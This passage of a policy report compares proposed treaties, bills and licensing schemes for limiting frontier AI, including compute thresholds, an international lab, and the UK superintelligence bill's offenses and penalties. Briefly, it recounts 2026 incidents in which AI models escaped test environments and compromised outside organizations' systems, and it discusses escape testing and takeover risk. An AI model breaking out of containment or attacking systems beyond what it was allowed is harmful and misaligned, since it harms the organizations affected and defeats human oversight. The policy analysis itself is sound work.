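The Parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds. Miotti and Wasil expected the limits to need lowering as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If the Parties followed that trend, the Danger Threshold would drop to about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP after three years, which sixteen H100s could pass in around 40 minutes. The moratorium threshold would fall to about 4 × 10²² FLOP, less than was used to train the smallest version of Llama 2. Miotti's later work sets higher limits.

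The conference's members are to "review" and "discuss" the thresholds, but the treaty does not specify whether changing one requires a majority or unanimous consent. Once the agency exists, Article VI would give it the power to change thresholds. Until then, a state could probably keep an existing limit by refusing to agree to a new one.

### The dispute over a multinational consortium

The treaty leaves out MAGIC, the Multinational AGI Consortium that its drafters had backed a few weeks earlier. The consortium would have been the only body allowed to train AI above a set computing limit. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, suggested a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and described a guarded facility cut off from the internet, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. Researchers would undergo background checks and could go to prison for revealing secrets.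 Member states would share the benefits, beginning with scientific and medical discoveries. Governments would require cloud companies, which already track the size of their customers' training runs, to block any run above the limit outside the consortium.

MAGIC's researchers would start with models at about GPT-4's level and try to build versions they could prove safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly move to more capable models, and if they failed, they would stop. In their policy paper, Miotti and Wasil also gave MAGIC the power to set the thresholds and certify national regulators.

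The treaty's Article II(1) has no exemption for such a body. The reader who had questioned "large concentrations" welcomed this and argued against ever adding one. In the reader's view, an international consortium, like TAISC's laboratory, would be no better than a company at keeping control of a dangerous model. The reader argued that if the limit is low enough to be clearly safe, governments will want to exceed it for their own projects, and if it is high enough that its safety is doubtful, MAGIC should not exceed it either. The reader added that people can accept a limit that applies to everyone but will resent one that exempts a favored group. Miotti and Wasil do not appear to have published a reply.

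The argument that TAISC's laboratory would reduce racing also supports MAGIC. Partly for that reason, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively favors an international project over private companies under regulation, adding that a monopoly could leave more time to deal with misaligned systems. It also lists drawbacks, including bureaucracy, weaker information security with more participants, and incompetence that could lead to an AI takeover. Hausenloy and his co-authors warn that MAGIC might find ways to get the same ability from a smaller model, and that if the method leaked, others could apply it to the largest models available.

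The objection is strong against a consortium that intends to build AGI on a schedule, but weaker against one that would really stop when its proofs failed, since careful experiments just above a cautious limit may be the only way to learn whether the limit is too strict. But governments that had funded the laboratory and been promised a share of the results would have reasons to keep it going.

Article VI of the treaty makes the future agency responsible for researching "highly powerful" AI and lets it lift the moratorium when it can build AGI safely. But Article II requires every Party to ban systems above 10²⁴ FLOP on its territory, and on a plain reading this includes the country that hosts the agency. The agency's researchers would therefore have to work below the limit or persuade the Parties to restore an exemption for the agency.

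## A Narrow Path (2024) and the British superintelligence bill (2026)

In October 2024 Miotti published a second plan, *A Narrow Path*, with Bilge, Kasten and Newport. Unlike his first plan, it puts national regulation before a treaty. It starts from the claim that nobody knows how to control AI far more capable than people, so attempts to build it risk human extinction. Wood (2024) lists Miotti as the lead author of *A Narrow Path* and as executive director of ControlAI. In 2026 ControlAI drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the British Parliament.

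The bill is national legislation and would bind no other state. This report covers it alongside the treaties because the same campaign group had to specify in it the offense and penalties that Miotti's 2023 treaty left to each Party.

### Licenses before a treaty

*A Narrow Path* has three phases. In the first, countries pass laws meant to stop anyone from building ASI for 20 years. In the second, they set up international institutions so that rivalry between states does not undo those laws. The third is a research program on how to measure intelligence and build AI that is safe by design.

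Under the 2023 treaty, states could instead have ratified first and looked for suitable laws later. Passing a domestic law first lets a country act without waiting for the United States or China. It also gives that country a working regulator, which a treaty body would need as a source of data. But the first country to act restrains its own companies while foreign rivals carry on.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes the strategy as "defense in depth", an engineering term for using several barriers in case one fails. The plan combines licenses based on computation, bans on dangerous capabilities such as self-improvement, and a requirement that developers justify the safety of their systems. A company that trained a strong model below the licensing threshold would still face the capability bans.

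In later briefs for lawmakers, ControlAI proposed a licensing scheme of this kind with numerical thresholds. It would require a training license for models above 10²⁵ FLOP, a compute license for cloud providers and data centers that run faster than 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and an application license for developers who build products on a licensed model. The training license threshold is ten times the level above which the 2023 treaty would have banned training altogether.

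The compute license covers much smaller operations. About a hundred H100 chips reach 10¹⁷ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Running at full speed, a site that size would need about 116 days to perform 10²⁴ operations and more than three years to perform 10²⁵. Licensing such small sites makes sense if the worry is that a developer will split one training run across many of them. Each operator would have to track its hardware and, like a bank, identify its customers, so a regulator could add up the computing power one customer had rented at different sites.

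To get a training license, a company would have to submit a detailed plan for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting down a system that poses unacceptable risk. The plan would have to match the voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the Seoul summit, so the briefs would make those commitments mandatory for anyone who wants to train a large model. This test is easier to pass than the one Miotti and Wasil had wanted, which was proof of acceptably low extinction risk, because a company can write a good shutdown plan for a model it does not understand.

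*A Narrow Path* sets a stricter test later in the process. Developers could deploy a system only after making a valid safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. An inconclusive evaluation should therefore block deployment, but it would not have stopped the training, and a model can escape or be stolen before anyone deploys it.

The regulators could stop a training run, close a whole project, revoke a license permanently, remove the team responsible and start prosecutions. ControlAI's brief for the United States adds setting safety standards and assessing new threats to their duties. The plan calls for these regulators to be independent of political decisions. That is a reasonable aim in Britain, where several regulators already work at arm's length from ministers, but it is much harder to imagine in China, where the Communist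 Party directs the state's regulators. A treaty that relied on independent national regulators would therefore need some outside check on them.

### The return of the international laboratory

*A Narrow Path* brings back the idea behind MAGIC, the consortium that the 2023 treaty left out. The plan's second phase calls for an International AI Safety Commission to oversee the agreed limits, a joint laboratory called the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), and an international tribunal for disputes.

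*Keep the Future Human* (2023, later revised), a book-length argument against building AGI, contrasts its own plan with *A Narrow Path*, which would send all frontier development through one international entity and rely on categorical bans. *Keep the Future Human* would instead combine caps on computation with legal liability and safety standards that rise with a system's risk. A developer who proved that its system was small, weak, narrow or controllable could escape the strictest liability. The book also endorses *A Narrow Path*, but expects that more centralized plan to take even more political will.

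That is probably right, because a state would have to give up more. Instead of licensing its own companies and keeping a domestic industry, it would hand frontier work to GUARD and have to trust a laboratory it shares with its rivals. The objection that MAGIC might lose control of a model also applies to GUARD. The tribunal could rule that a state had let a company train a model illegally, but it would depend on other states to enforce the ruling.

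### Four conditions and how to enforce them

The plan's prohibitions serve four conditions, which starship006 (2024), a blogger who criticized the plan, lists as follows:

- no AIs improving AIs;
- no AIs capable of breaking out of their environment;
- no unbounded AIs;
- a limit on general intelligence, so that no system reaches a superhuman level at general tasks.

They differ a lot in how well a court could use them as headings for a law. The first concerns an activity, which helps because inspectors can look at how a company works. But developers routinely use AI models to write code, generate training text and grade the output of other models. A strict reading would ban much of this, and a loose one would permit nearly all of it as long as a person signed off on the result. The blogger thought the conditions would be costly and the measures needed to meet them unpopular. Another commenter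 on the plan went further, arguing that a self-improvement ban would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful.

Evaluators can test the second condition by putting a model in a sealed environment and trying to get it to leave. An escape shows that the model can break out, but a failure to escape may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. The rule would also have to distinguish breaking out of a closed environment from leaving one that was open, as two incidents in 2026 show. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's models escaped their test environments in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anthropic then found that its own models had reached the internet and compromised three organizations, apparently because the company and its testing partner had misunderstood each other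 about the setup. The first case looks like a breach of the condition. In the second, the environment was not closed, so the incident does not show whether the models could have broken out of one that was.

The other two conditions are much harder to apply. An unbounded AI is, roughly, one whose developers cannot establish the limits of what it can do. There is no accepted method for establishing those limits for large language models, so a strict regulator could treat all of them as unbounded. The phrase "superhuman level at general tasks" has the same defects as the 2023 treaty's definition of AGI. In practice, regulators would have to rely mostly on a limit on computation.

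### The bill and its progress in Parliament

ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes the British bill as a first step toward an international agreement and credits the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg with helping to draft it. ControlAI published the text on 7 September 2026, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), and Sobel introduced the bill the next day.

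The British superintelligence bill is a private member's bill, meaning that an MP proposed it, not the government. Such bills rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually need ministers' support, which this one lacks. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government would not back the ban but was considering narrower measures on national security risks. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the second reading, where MPs first debate a bill's principles, was due on 13 November 2026. There is no sign that the bill has gone further.

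The provisions below come from ControlAI's own draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The version before Parliament may differ in small details. For example, Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes a definition that has "capability" where the draft has "capabilities".

### What counts as superintelligence

Section 3 defines ASI as any AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" through its ability to overpower, evade or undermine the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not refer to the system's intelligence or to FLOP.

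This definition avoids the argument about what human-level means, and a developer cannot get around it with a more efficient algorithm. It also covers systems that have the ability but have not used it. But it does not require the system to act on its own. Software that helps a foreign spy service break into police networks might qualify, even if it can do nothing else and people control it at every step. Sobel's earlier proposal for an emergency "kill switch", which the government rejected, had a narrower definition. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes it as covering systems that can compromise national security autonomously, escape human oversight and upset international stability.

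The other difficulty is that, to convict someone of building an ASI, a prosecutor would have to prove that the system could seriously damage national security. Nobody could safely test that, so expert witnesses would have to predict it. The bill deals with this by also criminalizing steps toward ASI, which it calls precursors, and most prosecutions would probably be for those.

### The offense and the state of mind it requires

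Under section 7, a person commits an offense by intentionally engaging in activities designed to develop an ASI or to help someone develop one. The authorities can therefore act before a system is finished. The anonymous moratorium draft required states to criminalize AGI but left open whether the crime depended on a finished system. Good intentions, compliance with a voluntary code of practice, and doing the work as a sideline to other research are not defenses.

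Section 7 of the bill counts certain work as helping to develop ASI even when nobody involved wants to build it. This includes any work designed to materially improve a "precursor skill". The bill names four such skills, which the AI must be able to perform without meaningful human direction: attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other high-risk technology. A company that deliberately trained a model to break into networks by itself would therefore commit the main offense, whatever the model's size.

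A person can also commit the offense through reckless disregard. This applies if there was a substantial risk that the work would develop or help develop an ASI, and the person either failed to consider the risk properly or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have. Since a House of Lords ruling in 2003, English criminal law has generally required that a reckless defendant actually knew of the risk, but under this bill a developer who never thought about it could be guilty.

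Suppose a company in London trains a model to write better software, and later tests show that the model has also become much better at breaking into networks. The company did not aim for this, so the intentional offense probably does not apply. But because a precursor skill has materially improved, the court must presume under section 8 that there was a substantial risk. It then considers how the company behaved. Section 13 requires the minister to prescribe precautions, such as filtering training data and not rewarding dangerous behavior during training. Breaking those rules in a relevant way is enough to prove recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary. If the company followed them, the court considers other factors, including whether it ignored warnings or test results.

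The example is ordinary because writing software and attacking it take overlapping skills. A frontier developer in Britain, such as Google DeepMind, would have trouble improving its general models without improving at least one precursor skill. To address this, the bill requires the minister to lay a statement before Parliament explaining why the precautions are adequate and go no further than the threat requires, and to review it at least every six months. How much ordinary research would remain legal depends heavily on those regulations.

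A separate offense covers "precursor accelerants", of which the bill names one, automated AI research. This is research in which AI systems with material autonomy do a substantial part of the work of improving AI. The offense makes a crime of what *A Narrow Path* prohibits under "no AIs improving AIs", and it is better defined. Section 6 lists the kinds of work covered, from choosing research hypotheses to designing chips. A system has material autonomy if it shapes the aims, designs or methods of the research and no person approved them before each material stage. Human approval at every such stage would keep a company within the law, but it might become a formality if an engineer approves hundreds of proposals a day without time to read them.

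| Condition in *A Narrow Path* | Counterpart in the bill |
|---|---|
| No AIs improving AIs | Offense of automated AI research, with an exception where people approve each stage |
| No AIs capable of breaking out | No direct ban; hacking is a precursor skill, and evading the authorities is part of the definition of ASI |
| No unbounded AIs | None |
| Limit on general intelligence | None; cloud providers must report on computing capacity |

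The bill also does not require developers to get a license to train a model, and no FLOP threshold triggers a duty. Instead, the Home Secretary designates the main suppliers of computing power, who must keep records of their customers and report their total capacity and largest users. Any supplier, designated or not, must report a suspicion that someone is using its computers for an offense. The government can inspect companies, test their models and order them to stop an activity. When a precursor skill approaches a dangerous level, it can order a stop for up to six months at a time, even if the company has broken no rule. The Home Secretary may delegate these powers to a public authority but remains responsible for their use, whereas *A Narrow Path* proposed an independent regulator.

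Some offenses would have no effect until the Home Secretary made regulations specifying the precursor skills and accelerants they cover. The minister "must" make these regulations, but the bill sets no deadline for them, so a government that disliked the law could delay. The rules on self-reporting and whistleblowers have a six-month deadline.

### Penalties

An individual who develops, deploys or operates an ASI faces up to life in prison. A company faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, the same maximum as under Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023. A company with a turnover of £20 billion could have to pay £2 billion, plus up to about £2.7 million for each day the offense continued. The court must also confiscate the models, training data, code and hardware involved and have them destroyed unless it needs them as evidence. The same penalties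 apply to automated AI research.

Penalties for lesser breaches are lighter. Hiding information or obstructing an inspector can lead to two years in prison, and suppliers who fail to report face civil penalties.

Employees can also be liable under section 22, which treats anyone who takes part in activities that contribute to another person's offense as having committed it. To avoid liability, an employee has to show that she did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known that she was, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A junior engineer who suspected what her employer was doing but stayed would fail this test, and only the sentencing rules, which take account of role and seniority, would help her. Employee liability may be the bill's strongest deterrent, since a company cannot build a system that its engineers refuse to work on.

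The draft has some mistakes that a parliamentary committee would need to fix. The provision setting the fine for ignoring the prescribed precautions cites section 13(7), which covers the minister's duty to review them, instead of section 13(9), which contains the offense. The immunity for whistleblowers covers offenses "under this Part", meaning the part on enforcement, but the main offenses are in other parts. Under a literal reading, an engineer who reported her own laboratory could still be prosecuted for having worked there.

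### Reach abroad

Section 38 limits the offenses to activities carried out in the United Kingdom. An activity qualifies if a substantial part of its technical, computational, operational or organizational steps takes place there. A London laboratory whose London staff did much of the work would be covered even if it rented chips in Texas, as would a foreign executive who directed a British team.

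Under ControlAI's bill, a British researcher who moved to California and built an ASI there would commit no offense. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act of 1996, which has the same maximum sentence of life imprisonment, does cover nationals abroad. The bill's territorial limit would also exclude most of the leading developers, since they do their main work in the United States or China. British courts would therefore have no jurisdiction over the system most likely to threaten British security under section 3.

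### The duty to seek a treaty

Under section 32 of the bill, the Home Secretary "must seek to secure" an international agreement whose main purpose is a worldwide ban on ASI, along with monitoring and restriction of precursors. The agreement should include inspections and enforcement good enough to give reasonable assurance that states are complying. It should also be open to new members and let Parties take measures to induce other states to join. Giving this duty to the Home Secretary is odd, since the Foreign Office normally leads on treaties.

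The word "seek" makes this a duty to try, much like the nuclear states' promise to pursue negotiations on disarmament. A minister who tried and failed would have complied, and a court would be reluctant to judge how hard she had tried. Other duties are easier to check. Britain would have to convene or co-host a ministerial meeting on ASI in each half of every year. The government would also have to report annually to Parliament on its negotiations and set out its objectives in the first report.

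Section 32 also briefly states what ControlAI had come to want from a treaty by 2026. It omits the joint laboratory, licenses and FLOP limits that the campaign had proposed earlier. These omissions give a minister more room to negotiate but no position on who, if anyone, may continue frontier research.

Sobel wrote on PoliticsHome that he had joined more than 125 parliamentarians who back ControlAI's call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, and argued that AI safety must be part of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Fewer have backed the bill, which goes further by seeking a ban. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

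ControlAI is also working with legislators in other countries. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in September that an American bill had the same aim. Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar want to ban the development of ASI, with a wider moratorium until the United States has safety rules, and to seek international agreement on it. Pinsent Masons thinks the bill is unlikely to get far in a Congress with a Republican majority. An American ban would matter far more than a British one because most of the companies are in the United States.

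## Proposals built on national licensing (2023 to 2026)

ControlAI's bill would ban one kind of AI and require no license for anything else. Several outlines published since 2023 would instead let companies keep building frontier models with a regulator's permission. Governments would need less political courage to adopt licensing than a ban, because they already license airlines, banks and nuclear plants. But licensing works only if a regulator can tell a safe system from a dangerous one.

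### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) to check how well each state regulates AI. Two of the paper's twelve authors worked at Microsoft and most of the others at universities or research institutes. National regulators would license companies, and the IAIO would certify countries whose laws met international minimum standards and whose regulators were able to enforce them.

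The main reason for this division of labor is secrecy. Inspectors who examine a model closely enough to judge its safety will learn much about how the company built it. States without a frontier industry might use an international inspectorate to collect those secrets, as some are believed to have done with the IAEA. If American officials inspect American companies, the secrets stay in the United States. The drawback is that other countries never see the models and can judge only the regulator.

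Under the plan, the leading AI states would first set up their own regulators, with licensing and liability laws, and help other countries build similar agencies by sharing methods and exchanging experts. Governments would meanwhile agree on minimum standards. A group of like-minded states would then found the IAIO, which would work out the standards in detail and audit each country against them. Participating states would restrict trade in AI products and chips with countries without a certificate.

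Trager and colleagues wanted governments to begin this work at a global summit and settle the structure within the following six months. The summit took place in Britain that November, but governments did not take up the plan.

The IAIO could be an independent nonprofit created without a treaty, like ICANN, which manages the internet's domain names. Countries would follow its standards to keep access to each other's markets. A small group of countries could start quickly, without waiting for parliaments to ratify a treaty. But a country that later weakened its rules would not be breaking a promise to the others and would lose only its certificate.

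Small countries could ask the IAIO to monitor their companies directly, while keeping the power to punish them. Trager and colleagues support this option with a remark by Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA. He compared the agency's inspections to those of an elevator company, and said that a sign saying the owner had inspected the elevator might be less credible. The remark also counts against the rest of the plan, under which the United States and China, where the most dangerous systems are likely to be built, would monitor their own companies.

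### The aviation, shipping and finance models

The IAIO borrows from three existing bodies. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards, audits how well each state supervises its airlines and publishes the results. Its members, rather than ICAO itself, can ground an airline. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may bar a country's airlines from American airports if that country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, and China recognizes foreign crew licenses only if the licenses meet those standards.

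The International Maritime Organization audits states in a similar way. Foreign ports may detain or turn away ships from a country that fails.

The Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, rates countries on eleven outcomes and places those with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list. Trager and colleagues want their proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) to assess results too, so a country with an excellent AI law but too few inspectors to enforce it should not get a certificate.

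Audits can also help weak regulators improve. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained its officials on site until they had resolved a serious safety concern.

An audit of a national regulator can miss serious mistakes, as the Boeing 737 MAX shows. The FAA was among the most respected regulators in the world when it approved the plane, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. An auditor checking the FAA's rules and staffing would not necessarily have found the fault in the flight-control software. After the second crash, China and the European Union protected themselves by grounding the plane before the FAA did. Countries could likewise block an AI model that a foreign regulator had wrongly licensed, but this would not protect them if the model had escaped its developer's control or if criminals had stolen it.

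The great powers also have more interests in common in aviation and nuclear weapons than in AI. All of them want safe airports, and the nuclear-armed states all want to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Trager and colleagues concede that the UN Security Council's permanent members have different interests in AI, and that some might use the IAIO to spy on rivals' companies. They suggest reserving board seats for the most advanced AI states, as the IAEA does for the most advanced nuclear states. That would make the United States and China more likely to join, but it would also give them influence over the body that decides whether to certify them.

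### Three licenses

A country could meet the IAIO's standards in several ways. The version that Trager and colleagues sketch has three licenses.

| License | Who needs it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Anyone developing or deploying a model above a limit such as 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance details of the training method, data and hardware; a risk evaluation by the company or outsiders; limits on access to the finished model |
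| Company | Firms that use more than a set amount of computation for training | Good security, responsible sharing of models, a record of past compliance |
| Data center | Operators above a size such as 1,000 advanced chips | No service to unlicensed firms or projects; a full account of chips bought; reports on customers who train frontier models |

Three months later, Miotti and Wasil chose the same figure, 10²⁴ FLOP, as the point where a ban should begin.

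The data-center license would make the other two much easier to enforce, because a company without a license would have trouble finding a data center to host it. But under the suggested size threshold, an operator with 900 H100 chips would need no license, so nobody would have to check that its customers had one. Those chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in 13 days at full speed, or in about a month at the 40% efficiency typical of real training. Trager and colleagues recognize a related danger, that developers might split a run across several small sites, and suggest that regulators consider the location of chips and the connections between them.

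Under the licensing plan, a regulator would learn what a company intended to do and what risks the evaluators had found, but the plan does not specify how much risk is too much. It leaves that to the IAIO's standards, which depend on an international consensus that did not exist in 2023.

The plan bans no system outright, however dangerous, and makes work unlawful only if it lacks a license. Countries would have to show the IAIO how they regulate but would not have to declare individual training runs. A register of advanced chips is optional. Countries would punish violations under national law with penalties and the loss of a license, but the plan sets no minimum penalty.

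The plan also leaves out AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues argue that military agreements take much longer to negotiate and that civilian rules could serve as a trial run. Companies build most frontier models, so the plan would cover most of them. But a government could avoid licensing by bringing a project under its own control.

### What the early proposals have in common

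In 2025, Scholefield and colleagues compared this plan with the other proposals of the previous two years. Many of the proposals combined a revisable limit on training computation with checks on the model and on the developer's security and management. Those that set such limits mostly relied on a treaty and a new international institution.

The proposals agreed much less on where to set the limit. PauseAI's figure, the highest, was ten thousand times Miotti and Wasil's Danger Threshold.

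The reviewers also found disagreement about whether treaties were realistic. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, for example, expected early progress to come from nonbinding agreements among existing bodies such as the UN and the G7, because treaties are slow to negotiate and ratify, and the United States, China and the EU take different approaches.

The agreement among the proposals is weaker evidence than it looks because a small group of people wrote many of them. Miotti worked on four of the reviewed texts. Lennart Heim co-wrote the IAIO plan and also wrote some of the main research on computation limits. Agreement among government negotiators would be stronger evidence, because they have to weigh the cost to their own industries.

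The review is more useful on how states could check compliance. Scholefield and colleagues rank customs records and financial intelligence as the most practical method, followed by satellites and other remote sensing, then inspections. Special hardware built into chips ranks last because it needs more research and might require governments to replace or modify chips already in use.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

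Scholefield and colleagues used the review to design their own treaty. Like most earlier proposals, it starts with a computation threshold, but it does not give a number. Government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, would set the number, decide how to count the operations and revise both. They could also add other measures.

This would let technical staff lower the limit without a diplomatic conference. Governments would also have to sign before they knew which of their companies the treaty would cover. Given the range of figures in the review, the difference could be very large.

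Above the threshold, the treaty requires three kinds of audit.

- Model audits combine evaluations with red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Safety institutes or other public bodies would carry out at least some of the evaluations, with access to the inside of the model and not only to its answers. They would test it during development, at intervals the institutes had approved.
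- Information security audits check whether an outsider could steal the model or tamper with it.
- Governance audits look at how the company manages risk and whether it has a "safety culture", a term from the nuclear industry. The IAEA assesses safety culture at nuclear sites by reading documents and interviewing staff about their attitudes to risk.

Accredited private firms could do the security and governance audits, which need less access to secrets. Scholefield and colleagues argue that governments could require both kinds of audit immediately, because other dangerous industries already have them. Methods for evaluating models are much less mature, but good security and careful management do not make a model safe if nobody understands how it works.

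The treaty is "conditional" because development may continue until the institutes find an unacceptable risk from loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use. The treaty's summary gives the network of institutes the authority to pause development, but in the detailed recommendations the institutes only make the finding, and the states "should ensure" that development stops. If a government wanted to protect its leading company, an institute with its own authority could still order the company to stop, whereas under the recommendations it could only tell the government what it had found.

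The condition for a pause is also unclear. One sentence says that the institutes "should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk". The next calls for a pause if they "determine that a model poses unacceptable risk". Suppose an institute tests whether a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the results are inconclusive. The institute is not convinced that the risk is acceptable, but it has not determined that the risk is unacceptable. The first sentence suggests that the developer should pause, while the second does not require it. Inconclusive results are common in a young science, so many decisions could depend on which sentence applies.

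The treaty also does not explain how the network would settle disagreements. Researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues expect that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own countries, and would have to accept each other's results. The American institute would then judge most American models for the whole network, which is also the weakness of the IAIO plan.

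In 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is an encouraging precedent, but the two countries are close allies and the companies were willing. The treaty also needs China as a member, and China had no official institute when the proposal appeared, although researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together did similar work.

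Unlike the IAIO plan, the treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian AI, so existing regulators would need much wider powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that exemptions for defense and national security recur in the countries it studied. The clearest example is the EU's AI Act, which excludes systems made only for military use.

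Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computation they use to an authority that each state designates. States would not have to send one another declarations on a fixed schedule, though they might accept international inspections. States would be responsible for enforcement, including pauses, but the treaty does not require them to criminalize violations or set any minimum penalty.

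### The Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework convention, a treaty that sets out broad aims and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. The convention would contain an objective, principles, a regular conference of the Parties, and procedures for reviewing progress and settling disputes. It would leave licensing, monitoring, bans and enforcement to a protocol on AI safety, one of nine possible protocols. In the paper's sketch of that protocol, developers and users of systems with "manageable" risk would need a license, which national authorities could issue under common standards. Only a joint international laboratory could build riskier systems, and nobody could build those with "unacceptable" risk until better controls exist. These duties are suggestions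 for negotiators, who would also have to decide how much risk belongs in each tier. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, recommend that a framework convention list its protocols in advance, with dates for negotiating them. Cass-Beggs and colleagues provide the list but not the dates. The wait for a protocol can vary. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol two years after the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, but the Kyoto Protocol came five years after the 1992 climate convention and took another eight to enter into force.

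### A plan from 2026

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the research group known for *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a plan for avoiding a race to superintelligence. It is a policy scenario, not a treaty text, and it combines a pause with controlled development. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* describes the plan.

In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop developing new models, while people keep using existing ones. By 2030 most countries have joined a consortium that manages AI development. For the next decade the consortium keeps AI at about the level of the best human experts while researchers look for ways to train AI systems to be honest and to verify that they are. The consortium begins relaxing the limits in 2040, after establishing that more capable systems are safe.

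An international body would therefore grant permission, based on whether researchers could verify a system's honesty. The plan calls for complete transparency in research, from which other countries would learn more than from a list of training runs. It forbids new models during the pause and anything above expert level afterward. ITmedia mentions no offense or penalty for a company that breaks the limit.

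A limit based on ability tracks the danger more closely than a FLOP threshold but is harder to apply. A model might write software better than any human and still be poor at planning a project, so the consortium would have to decide which skills count.

The plan puts the probability of human extinction from AI at 10% to 30%. It also forecasts that capped AI will do about 85% of human work by 2035 and pay for a dividend of around $1 million a year for each American. The dividend depends on an extreme forecast of about 100% economic growth a year, and governments shouldn't count on it when they decide whether to join.

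### Can a regulator judge that a system is safe enough?

All these proposals assume that someone can examine a frontier system and correctly decide whether work on it should continue, which campaigners for a ban doubt. In September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for "pacing" AI development, Miotti replied in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction and that only a worldwide prohibition could prevent it. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), he urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

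A licensing system assumes that a developer could meet the conditions for a license. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, no developer can meet the conditions for building one, and a regulator who issues a license has made a mistake. Pressure from a powerful national industry may well lead a regulator to issue one anyway.

The limits of current testing lend the objection some support. Scholefield and colleagues note that changing the wording of a test question can significantly alter a model's score, and that testers cannot foresee every way an AI system might cause harm. Cass-Beggs and colleagues, who support licensing, ask whether anyone can obtain enough assurance about an unprecedented technology. They cite John Downer, who studies technological risk and argues that airliners became so reliable because engineers kept designs fairly stable and learned from decades of accidents.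 In his view, tests alone could not have shown how safe the planes were. If he is right, the aviation model is less reassuring than the IAIO plan suggests, because regulators could not learn from accidents that cause human extinction.

Advocates of licensing can answer that a regulator need not rely on a single test, because a developer can combine evidence from evaluations, security and management in a safety case. Scholefield and colleagues describe early work on safety cases at Britain's AI Security Institute, including a template for showing that a model lacks the ability to mount serious cyberattacks. This kind of argument is fairly easy to check, but it no longer applies once the model has the ability. The developer must then show that its controls will hold, which is much harder.

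The escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment in July 2026 supports both sides. It happened during testing, so a license required only for release would have come too late. But a competent security audit might find poor containment before a test begins. Audits during development could therefore prevent some accidents, even if they could not show that a superintelligence was safe.

To deal with uncertainty, Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose that regulators collect a reasonable range of risk estimates and base their decision on the most cautious ones. Suppose governments accept a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, about the yearly limit that regulators commonly set for severe core damage at a nuclear plant. Three teams of experts assess a planned model and put the chance at one in a million, one in 50,000 and one in 500. The last estimate is twenty times the limit, so the regulator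 refuses the license. The company can try again if it finds evidence that rules out the worst estimate, which gives it a reason to fund better safety research.

This rule answers much of the objection, but it does so by making licensing resemble a ban whenever experts are unsure. It also shifts the argument to which estimates are reasonable. A few pessimists could block every frontier model, and a government that wanted to approve one could leave the pessimists off the panel.

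A ban also requires judgment. A FLOP limit is easy to enforce but is only a rough measure of danger, and a ban on superintelligence itself, like the one Miotti now supports, depends on predicting which projects would lead to it. The advantage of a ban is that no official can approve an exception. That is a good reason to ban systems that nobody can control, but not the much larger number of models whose risks regulators can assess.

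Most bans also need someone to decide when it is safe to lift them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studied this problem for an agreement that caps training computation and raises the cap in stages. None of the earlier arms and environmental treaties he examined specified conditions for ending the whole treaty because it had achieved its purpose. One option is a council of experts who decide when the risk has fallen far enough. But a state might disagree with the council about which risks matter, for example if it cared more about mass unemployment than about rogue AI, or it might be willing to take more risk. Companies with billions at stake would also work hard to meet the letter of any condition, whether or not they had made their systems safer.

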